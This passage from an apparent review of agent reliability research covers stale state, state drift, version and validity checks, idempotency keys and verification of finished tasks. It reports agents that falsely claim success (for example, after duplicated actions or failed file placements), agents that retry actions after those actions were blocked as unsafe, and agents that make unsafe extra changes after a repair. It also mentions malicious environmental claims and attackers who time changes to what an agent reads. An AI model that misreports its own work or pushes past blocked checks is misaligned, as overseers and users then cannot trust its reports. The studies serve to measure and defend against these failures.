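| Clinic, Opus 5: value against reminder | 13 | 0 | 3 | 0.00024 | 0.0029 |
| Clinic, Opus 5: reminder against nothing | 2 | 0 | 14 | 0.5 | Not significant |
| Insurance, Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | Not significant |
| Insurance, Sonnet 5 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.0078 | 0.078 |
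| Insurance, Gemini | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.0625 | Outside the 12 |

The last column corrects the $p$-values because running many tests produces some small ones by chance. Kadu and colleagues used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of the 12 values by 12, the next by 11, and so on. The clinic gain from showing the value is still clearly significant after this correction. Sonnet 5's gain passed the test the researchers had fixed in advance, but its corrected $p$-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

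That correction may be too strict for Sonnet 5. The researchers settled the list of 12 comparisons after seeing the insurance results, and it includes some from an experiment they never ran. Still, a rise from one success to nine, with no task changing from success to failure, is fairly good evidence. Gemini's result is weaker. Only five tasks came out differently, so the lowest possible $p$ was 0.0625, above the 0.05 threshold. Opus 5 had no room to improve on the insurance task, so its result doesn't show whether the display helps in general.

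Even the clinic result doesn't show why displaying the value works. The display saves the agent some navigation, makes the location hard to miss, and may contradict what the agent read earlier, and the experiment can't separate these effects. It also doesn't measure how much harm the change did, because the main comparisons include no runs in which the record stayed the same. A few control runs did pass, including three clinic runs in which a different session moved.

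#### Why the rows don't rank the models

Opus 5 failed every clinic task without extra information and passed every insurance task. The wording may partly explain the difference. The insurance instruction names the policy page, specifies the limit "as it stands when you approve", and includes a warning that the agent can't change an approval afterwards. The clinic instruction has no similar reference to the state of the record at the time of booking. But Sonnet 5 and Gemini received the same insurance instruction and almost never went back to the page, so the wording wasn't enough by itself.

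The three insurance rows aren't a fair comparison between models either. Gemini received each screenshot directly in the request, while the Claude models had to open a file, and Sonnet 5's logs record it doing so on only 217 of 297 steps. The programs that called the models and the settings those programs could control also differed. Kadu and colleagues decided to test Gemini after seeing the Claude results, and they used the same ten claims. Each model had one attempt per claim and condition, so it's unknown how much the scores would vary between attempts. A clinic experiment with Sonnet 5 stopped after 21 of its 51 planned runs, and the researchers draw no conclusion from it.

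The comparisons within each row are more useful, especially for application designers. Showing the current value on the confirmation page is a small software change, but in the clinic task it took Opus 5 from almost always failing to almost always succeeding.

### Believing a claim without checking it

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and believe in a change that never happened. Suppose a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to a particular address, and the agent finds a notice that a newer address has replaced it. The original address still works, and the agent could confirm this, but it sends the report to the new one.

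Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) use this example in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* to introduce EnvTrustBench, a benchmark of outdated, wrong or malicious claims that an agent encounters while it works. They started from 11 scenarios, such as choosing a backup to restore, fixing a software build, or deciding whether a database migration may go ahead. An AI system turned each scenario into five test cases with files, web pages, an instruction and a grader.

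Every case has a correct path, a false path that the misleading claim supports, and at least one way for the agent to discover the truth. Sheng and colleagues included a case only if a program could observe and score all three. In one scenario, the agent has to choose the address for an export job, and it can identify the right one from the job request, an index and the active registry entry. The instruction doesn't mention the false path or suggest a check. "Checkable" therefore means that the agent could discover the truth, whether or not anything prompted it to.

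Sheng and colleagues tested 14 combinations of a model and the software around it, running each case five times. Of the 3,850 runs, 3,206 (83.3%) ended on the false path. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, did so in 55.3% of its runs, and the worst, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, in 96.4%. The software made a difference for some models, such as Qwen3.6-Plus, which ended on the false path in 67.3% of its runs in Codex and 89.5% in OpenClaw.

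The same model can behave very differently from one scenario to another, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never took the false path in the database migration scenario but always took it when choosing a source for billing data. In one migration success that Sheng and colleagues examined in detail, the agent read a helper script it had downloaded, recognised that running the script would overwrite the migration decision, and consulted the current records before writing the decision itself.

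The software around the model does little to help it notice outdated information. Sheng and colleagues inspected the source code of four open-source agent programs. All four can enforce controls on actions such as running commands or writing files, but none can force the agent to confirm a claim before acting on it, and none keeps general records of how current a piece of evidence is. A user may therefore be asked to approve a command with no sign that the agent chose it based on an old web page.

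The 83.3% is not an estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because every case contains a trap. The system that generated the cases also used results from earlier rounds to guide later ones, which may have steered it towards traps that work. More importantly here, EnvTrustBench fixes the true state before each run begins. It therefore measures whether agents resolve bad evidence about an unchanging world, which is closer to revision than to updating, and can't show how well they notice that a fact has changed since they read it.

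Still, the result limits what one can conclude from the clinic experiment. Opus 5 did well there when it accepted the displayed location, which came from the clinic's own database. An agent that accepts every new value will do well in that test but badly in this one. The agent has to check where a value came from as well as how recent it is.

### When the new fact is already in context

Most of the agents that failed in the insurance runs had never seen the new limit. But an agent can also act on an old fact when the new one is already in its context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "state drift". Better retrieval can't fix it, because the agent already has the information.

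To measure how common drift is, Fan and colleagues used a version of LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, in which the prompt contains every fact needed for the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 36 of 306 questions wrongly. LLM judges attributed 16 of these failures to drift, making it the largest single cause, at 44% of failures and about 5% of all questions. Most of the rest were other kinds of error, such as answers in the wrong format. Human annotators tended to find less drift than the judges, so Fan and colleagues treat the judges' figure as an upper bound.

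Drift accounted for 10 of 14 failures on questions whose answers depended on several conversations, but only 2 of 8 on questions about a single fact that had changed. These samples are small, but models seem to have less trouble replacing a fact than working out what else the new fact affects. For example, an agent might remember that a meeting has moved from Thursday to Friday and still order lunch for Thursday.

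Fan and colleagues then built StateMemBench to test this under controlled conditions. A program generates a sequence of events, such as a new value, a temporary exception or a withdrawn decision, and replays them to compute the correct final answer. An LLM turns the events into conversations spread over many sessions. The program also computes the answer a reader would give if it failed to account for the changes, so the grader can tell drift from other errors. In some scenarios the old answer is still correct, which catches systems that discard information too readily.

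The benchmark is hard even though the shorter conversations contain only about 3,000 tokens (word fragments), well within what current models can read at once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the up-to-date answer to 14.9% of the questions when it had the whole conversation in its prompt. The best existing alternative raised this to 20.5%.

Fan and colleagues' method, StateMem, reached 36.3%. It stores each fact separately, with links to the facts it depends on. When a fact changes, an ordinary program follows the links and marks everything that depends on it as possibly out of date, and the model then works out the answer again from the marked list. In the lunch example, moving the meeting would mark the lunch order. Adding a simpler version of the method as a final step to six other memory and retrieval systems raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points. The researchers attributed 15 to 32 of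 those points to the structure itself, based on a comparison with extra text of the same length and cost. These gains were measured on the researchers' own benchmark, where the conversations state every dependency outright, while real conversations often leave dependencies for the reader to infer.

#### Notes that outlive the facts

Some agents also save notes for later tasks, and a note can stay wrong long after the agent has seen the correct value. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo et al., 2026) studies this with ReScopeBench, which gives an agent 16 to 32 tasks in a row in the same simulated workplace. Between some tasks, a rule or the location of a resource changes without notice. The benchmark has 18 workplaces and 26 changes, and a limited budget prevents the agent from looking everything up again each time.

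The researchers tested 20 models, including some of the newest. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average task score, 81.1 out of 100, but scored only 50.4 on the first task after a change. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 77.5 to 42.1. The tasks also differ in other ways, so old notes may not explain the whole drop. The notes themselves are more direct evidence, since after the first affected task, no model had correctly recorded more than 38% of what it needed to update.

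Huang and colleagues picked out 487 cases in which an agent's notes had been correct before the change. In these cases, the agents were much better at preserving information that was still valid than at correcting what had changed. After the first affected task, the notes contained 21% of the new information, and after the fourth, 65%. Over the same four tasks, the notes retained between 88% and 91% of the information that was still valid.

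In one workplace, a simulated file system, the researchers could also tell whether an agent had seen the new value. They followed 122 model-fact pairs in which the model had once recorded the fact correctly. By the fourth task after the change, the agent had read the new value in 118 of them, but in 26 of those 118 its notes were wrong or incomplete. In 12 of the 26, it had never recorded the new value correctly, and in the other 14 it had done so and then lost it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, wrote the new identifiers in one place and left the old ones in another, so its notes contradicted each other.

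Good notes help but don't guarantee success. In a comparison of requests within the same tasks, agents in the file system and one other workplace fulfilled 95% of requests when their notes contained everything necessary and 71% when something was missing. Agents with complete notes still failed on 21 of 1,014 requests. Agents with incomplete notes succeeded on 458 of 1,226, often enough to show that they can find missing information as they work.

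The changes in ReScopeBench happen between tasks, so the benchmark tests how an agent handles information from earlier tasks more than whether it notices changes during a task. An agent can also rely on outdated information within a single long task if it writes a summary early on and uses it later. Rereading the source won't help if the agent then goes back to a summary that still has the old value.

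### Whether a missed silent change is the agent's fault

Blaming an agent for missing an unannounced change may seem unfair. In the version of the clinic task that displayed nothing extra, Opus 5 had read the location correctly and had no sign that it had changed. Many people filling in the same form would not recheck it either. An agent that reread everything before every action would be slow and expensive, and might run out of actions before it finished.

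Kadu and colleagues accept part of this objection. They point out that a failure in this condition doesn't show that the agent ignored an update it knew about, and they don't treat not checking again as a breach of the instruction. They still count the run as a failure because they score the booking, not how the agent arrived at it.

The agent could still have returned to the record before it confirmed the booking, because the source stayed open the whole time. Opus 5's insurance runs show that a model can do this within its action limit, even when no change is announced. Having read the right address earlier doesn't help a user who arrives at the wrong clinic.

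The strength of the reply depends on what information the agent had. The reply is convincing in the insurance task, where the user asked for the limit in force at approval, said where to find it and warned that the approval was final. An agent that relied on an earlier reading didn't do what the user asked. The clinic reminder also gave the agent a fair chance, since it suggested a check and supplied the link, even though it didn't indicate that anything had changed. The objection is stronger when the agent has neither a reminder nor instructions like those in the insurance task. The obvious remedy in that case is for the clinic's software to show the current location before the user or agent confirms.

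Scoring the outcome is fair in all of these cases, because the goal condition is false regardless of who is responsible. Calling the failure negligence also requires evidence that the agent had a reason to check and could have done so with reasonable effort. In state drift, by contrast, the agent already has the new fact.

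## Checking state before and after a service call

An agent can reread a record, get the correct value and still act wrongly, because the record may change before the agent acts. It can also act correctly without finding out, because the service's response may get lost. For example, when an agent emails invitations to a meeting, a manager may reassign the room while the agent is writing the message, and the connection to the mail system may break before the agent learns whether the message was sent.

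### Version checks and validity checks

Many databases can check, at the moment of writing, whether a record has changed since the agent read it. Each record has a version number that goes up with every edit. The agent's software sends the number it read along with the write, and the database applies the write only if the number is still the same. The database compares and writes in a single step, so the record can't change in between.

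However, a version check blocks the action after any change to the booking, even a harmless one. Suppose someone adds a note about the projector just before the agent confirms its provisional hold on the room. The note raises the version number, so the database refuses the confirmation even though the hold is still good. A validity check instead tests the facts the confirmation depends on: the hold belongs to this team, it hasn't expired, and the room seats ten.

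Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these checks on 16 operations that an agent might carry out on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone a role. In one, an agent is about to promote a snapshot of some data, which makes it the official copy. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation and is at version 17. Whether the write goes through depends on what changes next and on the check:

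| Change before the write | Check for any change in the system | Version check | Validity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now fails, version 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| An audit counter goes up, version 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Somebody writes a note elsewhere, still version 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

Three small open models proposed 3,456 actions. The researchers saved these proposals and replayed each one under every check, first in a simulator and then on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They also ran scripted trials on PostgreSQL in which the proposed action was always right for what the agent had seen. A second program changed the data exactly between the agent's read and its write. For each check, there were 1,600 trials in which the change made the action unsafe, 1,600 in which it was harmless and 320 with no change. The table gives percentages of all trials or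 proposals:

| Check | Scripted: unsafe writes | Scripted: safe writes blocked | Model proposals: unsafe writes | Model proposals: safe writes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 0 | 39.3 | 0 |
| Reread and check, then write separately | 45.5 | 0 | 39.3 | 0 |
| Any change in the system | 0 | 45.5 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Version number written by the model | 0 | 36.4 | 4.9 | 33.4 |
| Version number recorded by the software | 0 | 36.4 | 0 | 31.5 |
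| Validity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simulator gave the same figures as the PostgreSQL replay for the four checks it included. In the scripted trials, the version check blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a harmless change, and the validity check blocked none. How much this difference matters in practice depends on how often harmless changes occur. The researchers set them at half of all changes in this test.

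Rereading the record just before writing did no better than having no check when a second program always changed the record between the reread and the write. When changes arrived at random times, the unsafe-write rate was at most 0.2% with rereading, but reached 66% without any check in one of the busiest settings. Rereading just before writing therefore removes most of the risk from accidental changes, but it can't guarantee a safe write.

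The version number should also come from the software, not the model. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had been shown. If it saw 17 and wrote 18, and an edit then moved the record to version 18, the numbers matched and the unsafe write went through. This happened in 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's proposals. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number faithfully, and their rate was at most 1.1%.

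#### When the list of facts is incomplete

A validity check catches only the problems that its conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that expires before the agent grants a role. The validity check let all five through in every trial. The version check stopped the three that altered the record itself. Because the version check can catch problems that nobody thought to list, there is good reason to prefer it when the conditions are uncertain and a needless refusal does little harm.

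Both checks missed the two dangers that involved other records. One was deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The researchers first made the delete command test whether another job was using the file. This worked when the other job had already saved its reference to the file, but failed in all 100 trials in which the job was still saving it. Deletion was safe in every trial when both programs had to lock the file's record before doing anything else.

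The invitations are harder still, because the room's status is in the calendar but the mail system sends the invitations. The agent can't check the room and send in a single step, and the two systems share no lock. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which one service confirmed that the agent had permission and a separate database then made the change. In 9.1% of scripted trials, the write was unsafe because someone had withdrawn the permission after the check. The best an agent can usually do is check the room immediately before sending the invitations and again afterwards.

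Another advantage of a validity check is that it can give the reason for a refusal. The researchers blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often the models tried to carry them out anyway. The models did so in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 26.6% when they were given the current record, and to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and its current value. All of these models were small enough to run locally, and larger ones may need less help.

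### Narrowing the gap between check and use

Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use". An attacker who controls what an agent reads could change it at the right moment, so developers can't rely on such changes being rare.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested three defences on 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced their number from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of them in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Merging the check and the action into one tool worked better, cutting the average gap between them in the messaging tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all three defences, the share of runs containing a risky sequence fell from 12% to 8%, or by about three tasks,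 and the gap in the remaining risky runs was 95% shorter.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for agents that use a web browser. It records changes to the page while the model is deciding what to do, and cancels the action if it finds any. They ran one agent ten times on each of 14 web pages and counted a page as a failure if any run went wrong. The agent failed on all 14 pages without the defence and on none with it. Warning the agent in the prompt that pages might change made no difference, much like the reminder in the clinic task. The defence left a gap of about 0.13 seconds unprotected, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning, and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

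This defence has the same weakness as a version check. It cancels the action after any change it monitors for, even if the change doesn't affect what the agent is about to do. On a page that keeps loading advertisements, it could often interrupt the agent needlessly.

### What a timeout can mean

When the call that sends the invitations times out, the agent can't tell from the timeout alone whether the mail system never received the request, is still working on it, or sent everything but the reply was lost.

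Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score an agent's decision after a timeout by working out its result in each case. Applied to the invitations, their scheme gives the number of copies that each guest receives:

| Agent's decision | Request never arrived | Still in progress | Sent, but the reply got lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume success | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again as a new request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
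| Send again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A second invitation is only a nuisance, but the same mistake with a payment charges the customer twice.

The last row relies on an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking a booking as confirmed is idempotent, but sending an email is not. To make the email request safe to repeat, the agent's software attaches a unique label, the key, to it. The mail system stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result instead of sending the email again.

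The protection works only if the original request included the key, because the service can't match a later key to a request that had none. The repeated request must also have the same content, and the service must still have the key stored. Under *RetryBench*'s rules, the service stores it for 24 hours.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the request itself:

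$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{type of action},\ \text{content},\ \text{time period}).$$

The time period lets the agent send an identical message next week as a new request. The software should compute $k$ once and keep it, because recomputing it after the period ends would produce a different key and remove the protection.

### Testing the effect instead of the reply

If the service doesn't accept keys, the agent can do a read-back and resend only if the invitations are missing. It needs a precise idea of what to look for. Mansoor and colleagues describe a tool call as $(a, r, S, S')$, where $a$ is the action, $r$ the response, and $S$ and $S'$ the authoritative states before and after it. They call a tool atomic if the response always tells the agent exactly how the state changed:

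$$r \equiv (S \to S').$$

Real services often break this rule. Besides timing out, a service may show a change late, apply only part of it, or reject it because somebody else has edited the record since the agent read it. The postcondition $C(S')$ therefore equals 1 if every expected effect of the action is present in $S'$, and 0 otherwise, regardless of the service's response. The agent can test it even when no response arrives.

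#### Partial writes

For recording an invoice, the postcondition is

$$C(S') = [\text{row exists}] \land [\text{invoice number matches}] \land [\text{amount matches}].$$

An agent that tests only whether the row exists can report a false success. If the service crashes after creating the row but before filling in the amount, the test still passes. Likewise, an invitation that reached only six of ten guests would pass a test for whether an invitation exists, so the test has to compare the guest list with the team.

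A postcondition can also omit how many times an action should occur. Mansoor and colleagues use a task that requires the agent to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. Their published postcondition covers the account's status and activation time, but not the number of messages.

#### Delayed visibility

Checking a service's state after an action can also make a success look like a failure. Many services keep several copies of their data and update some of them late. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes a simulated mail service in which a sent message takes 120 seconds to appear in a search of the Sent folder. An agent that searches after 30 seconds finds nothing, and if it takes this as proof of failure, it sends the message again.

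The verifier that Mansoor and colleagues propose can therefore answer "true", "false" or "unknown". An empty Sent folder after 30 seconds should count as "unknown", and the agent should wait and look again. But the search result is the same whether the message is missing or just late, so the verifier can give the right answer only if its developer knows about the delay.

#### How much the checks helped

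Mansoor and colleagues implement these ideas in a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools. After an unclear response, the wrapper waits and tests the postcondition. It stops if the result is "true", waits again if it is "unknown", and resends with the same key if it is "false", with at most one retry.

They tested the wrapper with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, on the customer and invoice tasks in a simulator. At the highest fault level, the chance of a timeout was 35%, of delayed visibility 25%, of a partial write 15% and of a conflicting edit 10%. Each percentage in the table comes from 25 runs:

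| Task | Faults | Success without wrapper | Success with wrapper | Repeated actions without wrapper | Repeated actions with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

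The wrapper clearly reduced repeated actions, although the drop was not statistically significant for the customer task at the low and medium fault levels. The success rates call for more caution, because the agent with the wrapper succeeded in every customer run at the highest fault level but still repeated an action in 20% of them. The test of success therefore can't have required that nothing happen twice. The comparison also favors the wrapper, because the prompt for the agent without it said to retry immediately, without checking and without a key. An agent without those instructions might have done better.

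In a separate experiment on the customer task, the researchers tested a version of the wrapper that checks but never retries. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and repeated actions in 20%. The full wrapper succeeded in about 72% and repeated actions in 28%, while the agent that retried without checking succeeded in 58% and repeated actions in 42%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the check. A retry can fix an action that really failed, but the extra call can also go wrong. The study covered only two tasks and one model, so it can't show whether never retrying is better in general.

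### When a read-back can't settle the question

The wrapper can fail when the original request is still in progress. The agent looks for the invitations, correctly finds that none have gone out, and sends them. Then the original request also goes through, and the invitations go out twice.

Li proves that checking cannot solve this problem without further information. Suppose the call times out at time $t_0$, and any effect takes a further time $\lambda$ to become visible. In one case the service never acts, and in the other it acts at $t_0 + \delta$. To guarantee that the task is completed in the first case, the agent must resend by some time $t_0 + T$. If $\delta > T + \lambda$, the agent observes the same things in both cases until then, so it also resends in the second case and the action happens twice.

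The proof does not apply if the service guarantees that no request stays in progress for longer than $\Delta$. The agent can then wait until $t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$ and rely on the state it reads. Few services guarantee this. An agent that uses an idempotency key doesn't need the guarantee, because the late request and the repeated request carry the same key and the service acts on only one of them.

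Li then measured how often this happens, using six simulated services, nine recent models and 25,930 runs. A log of completed actions showed any duplicates. Each task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. When the service had acted and only the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked first, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. Weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the request was still in progress, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Liu and colleagues cite the figures for two individual models, 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model did better, but the proof means no model can avoid every duplicate by checking alone if it also has to finish the task every time.

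Results were worst, at 74%, when the network delivered one request twice. The agent received an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to look for a problem. Only a key on the original request would have helped.

Most of the actions in these services didn't accept a key. When Li changed the services so that every action did, the models attached keys in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. When delays varied unpredictably between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour of waiting per run prevented fewer duplicates than the keys did. Software that retried automatically cut the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%.

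The agents seldom detected the duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, they reported the task as completed. These reports were false successes because the user had asked for each action to happen exactly once.

#### Using the right key

A key protects the user only if the agent reuses the right one. Liu and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models that a call had timed out and that repeating it with its original key was safe. In some versions, the prompt also contained a second key that offered no protection. Sol and Terra, two of the models, reused the original key in all 40 decisions under every version. The third, Luna, depended heavily on the wording:

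| Description of the second key | Luna reused the original key | Luna retried with the wrong key | Luna waited or left the matter open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40/40 | 0/40 | 0/40 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39/40 | 0/40 | 1/40 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22/40 | 0/40 | 18/40 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10/40 | 11/40 | 19/40 |

The misleading label "candidate recovery key" unsurprisingly misled a model, but even the accurate label "unrelated" stopped Luna from making a safe retry almost half the time. Counting duplicates would not reveal this problem, because waiting never creates one. The models also had reasoning turned off and made a single decision about each of four similar software tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents mix up keys in ordinary work. As with version numbers, the simplest precaution is to let the software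 store the key and attach it to every retry.

### Ignored failures and easy timeouts

In the *MIRAGE-Bench* cases where an action has no effect, the only sign of failure is an unchanged screen, whereas a timeout warns the agent that something may be wrong. To build some of these cases, the researchers took recorded runs from a simulated company and found the steps where an agent switched from one colleague's chat to another's. They replaced the next view of the screen with the previous one, as if the click had done nothing. They then asked each model for its next action, which would be a message to the wrong colleague if the model didn't notice that the chat hadn't changed.

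Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, but it still carried on as if the action had worked, or otherwise mishandled the failure, in 20.5% of cases. The rate was 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38.5% for GPT-4o and 56.4% for two Llama models. Some agents noticed the problem but then made up the information they were supposed to ask for. The model that judged the answers agreed with human judges on only about 76% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. The tested models date from 2024 to mid-2025, so the rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current ones. Li's newer models did much better at checking after a lost reply, but an error message prompted them.

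Other tests make timeouts look easier to handle than they are. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injected faults into scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks, using agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are also old models. The agents passed 98.75% of runs when the only faults were timeouts, 97.5% when they were partial responses and 93.75% when they were rate limits, where a service refuses calls that come too quickly. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst results differ by four runs.

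The score for timeouts is high because, in the published pseudocode, a simulated timeout returns an error message without running the tool, so retrying is always right. An agent that repeats every failed call without checking would do well on this test, but it would send the team two invitations whenever the first call succeeded and only the reply was lost.

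## Choosing when to check and for how long

A read-back gives the agent the authoritative state at only one moment. An early read can miss an effect that arrives late, and a read that was correct at the time can support a report that soon stops being true. Each check also uses resources, so an agent or verifier needs a plan for when to check, how often, and when to stop.

### Late effects and short-lived successes

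In an eventually consistent system, one site accepts a change immediately and the copies at other sites catch up later. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, had agents copy files between storage sites in Onedata, a live system of this kind. In 56 runs without a deliberate fault, 37 files reached the target site while the researchers were recording. None had arrived after 10 seconds, 15 had after 20 seconds, and 33 had after 30 seconds. In the other 19 runs, the agent had never started the transfer or had aimed it at the wrong target. A read-back at 10 seconds would have found nothing in any of the 56 runs, so an agent couldn't have used it to tell a slow transfer from a missing one.

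The state can also be right when the agent checks it and wrong a moment later. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in running business software, tested an extreme case. In one altered task, a process outside the agent's reach re-applied a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent also had to state whether it had resolved the fault. On the original task, one configuration of model and software repaired the fault and correctly reported this in all 17 runs. On the altered task, the same configuration wrongly reported the fault resolved in 11 of 17 runs. Before each false report, the agent had made a test write that succeeded in the short gap before the fault came back.

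Fu and colleagues offer this as evidence about their verifier, which rejected all 11 false reports, and not about agents. They tested only one configuration, and few real faults return every second. But the agents did check, and their readings were correct but covered too little time.

Checking again helps only if the checks are far enough apart. If the state is good for a fraction $f$ of the time, $k$ checks at unrelated moments all pass with probability $f^k$. Suppose the database accepts writes for half of each second. One check then passes half the time, while five all pass about 3% of the time. Five checks within a hundredth of a second reveal little more than one, because they nearly always fall in the same good or bad period. A test immediately after the agent's own repair reveals even less, because the agent has just restored the good state and the test almost always falls in a good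 period.

### Repairs that don't survive

Ten models worked on 20 standard Incident-Arena tasks, with an hour to find and fix the fault in each. After the agent stops, the verifier keeps traffic running for 180 seconds and measures successful requests, response times and errors. It also restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger to check whether the repair is still in place.

In 782 of 1,948 failed runs, the repair worked when the agent declared itself finished but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger. Watching for longer may not reveal this problem. A corrected setting held only in memory works until the program restarts, which could be weeks later. A verifier can find out sooner by restarting the program, although on a live service that may need the owner's permission.

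In 756 of the failed runs (a run can count towards both figures), the agent declared itself finished while the service was still outside its normal range. Some of these agents had made the complete, correct repair but stopped before it took effect, for example while a queue was still clearing. More often, the fault had left damage, such as duplicated records, that somebody had to clean up before the service would recover.

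Agents that took longer to finish did worse. Among runs with a complete repair, 72% passed if the agent finished within two minutes of its last correct action, 60% if it took two to ten minutes, and 19% if it took longer. The pattern also held within individual tasks, so task difficulty doesn't explain it. On 11 of the 12 tasks with enough runs to compare, agents that finished within two minutes did better than those that took five minutes or more, by 20 percentage points on average.

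One reason is that many agents kept making changes after a complete repair. The pass rate was 70% when the agent made no further changes and 53% when it did. Some agents moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time, and others corrected a connection limit and then raised it past its permitted maximum. The extra changes may not have caused all of the difference, because an agent that can see its repair isn't working has more reason to continue. Still, an agent waiting for a system to recover should only read the system's state unless a reading gives it a specific reason to act.

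### Five ways to accept a finished task

Orzechowski and colleagues used two tasks to test how someone should decide whether to accept an agent's work. In the placement task, the agent copies a file to a named site and confirms that it arrived. The goal condition is that the target site holds the expected number of bytes. In the deletion task, the agent removes a file from every site. The goal condition is that the file's path is gone and no site still holds any of its bytes. The deadline was 30 seconds.

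Seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted each task eight times, which gives 56 runs per task. In 56 more placement runs, the researchers added a 35-second delay to the transfer. No file could then arrive in time, although the service accepted the agents' calls and its health indicators stayed green. They applied five rules to the same recordings:

- Self-report: accept if the agent says that the task is complete.
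- Calls and health: accept unless a call fails or the service raises an alarm.
- LLM judge: have Claude Sonnet 5 read the agent's actions and final answer, without access to the service.
- One read: read the state of the service once, when the agent reports.
- Polling to the deadline: test the goal condition every three seconds, and accept if any reading up to the deadline satisfies it.

| Rule | Placement: failures accepted (of 23) | Placement: successes not accepted (of 33) | Delayed placement: failures accepted (of 56) | Deletion: failures accepted (of 16) |
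|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Calls and health | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| LLM judge | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One read | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Polling to the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are there by definition, because the researchers used that rule to decide which runs had succeeded. The other rows show how far the results of each less demanding rule differ from that rule's.

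With self-report, agents claimed success in 21 of the 23 failed placements and never reported finishing nine of the successful ones. Monitoring calls and health did worst under the delay, where it counted 47 of 56 failures as successes because nothing it monitored had gone wrong.

The judge almost never accepted a failure, but it also accepted few successes. It turned down 20 of 33 successful placements and all 40 successful deletions. Some of this was a formatting problem, since the scoring program couldn't read eight of its placement answers and counted them as undecided. Because the judge accepted no deletions at all, its zero in the deletion column isn't evidence that it can recognize a failed one.

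#### What the agents had read

Nearly all of the agents that falsely reported a placement had checked first. Orzechowski and colleagues classified what each of the 21 had seen:

| What the read-back showed | False reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing at the target site | 6 |
| A successfully submitted transfer job, with zero bytes at the target | 5 |
| The file in place, but only after the deadline | 5 |
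| A total for the whole folder, which the agent took for the file's size | 4 |
| No read-back | 1 |

An instruction to check before reporting would therefore have changed one case at most. Nine agents read the wrong thing, and a precise postcondition would have helped them, because neither a submitted job nor a folder total shows that this file has arrived. Six read the right thing and ignored it, which no improvement to the check can fix. The five late reports described the folder correctly but missed the time limit. (When the researchers replayed the recordings against different deadlines, they counted four late arrivals, not five, and they don't explain the difference.)

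#### Why one read worked for placement but not deletion

Reading the state once, when the agent reports, produced one error in 56 ordinary placements but accepted 9 of the 16 failed deletions as successful. Orzechowski and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it may come from the two goal conditions.

A file has arrived once the target site holds the expected number of bytes. A deletion is complete only when the file is gone from every site, and its steps can finish at different times. The path can disappear while one site still holds the data, so a reader who looks up the path wrongly concludes that the file is gone.

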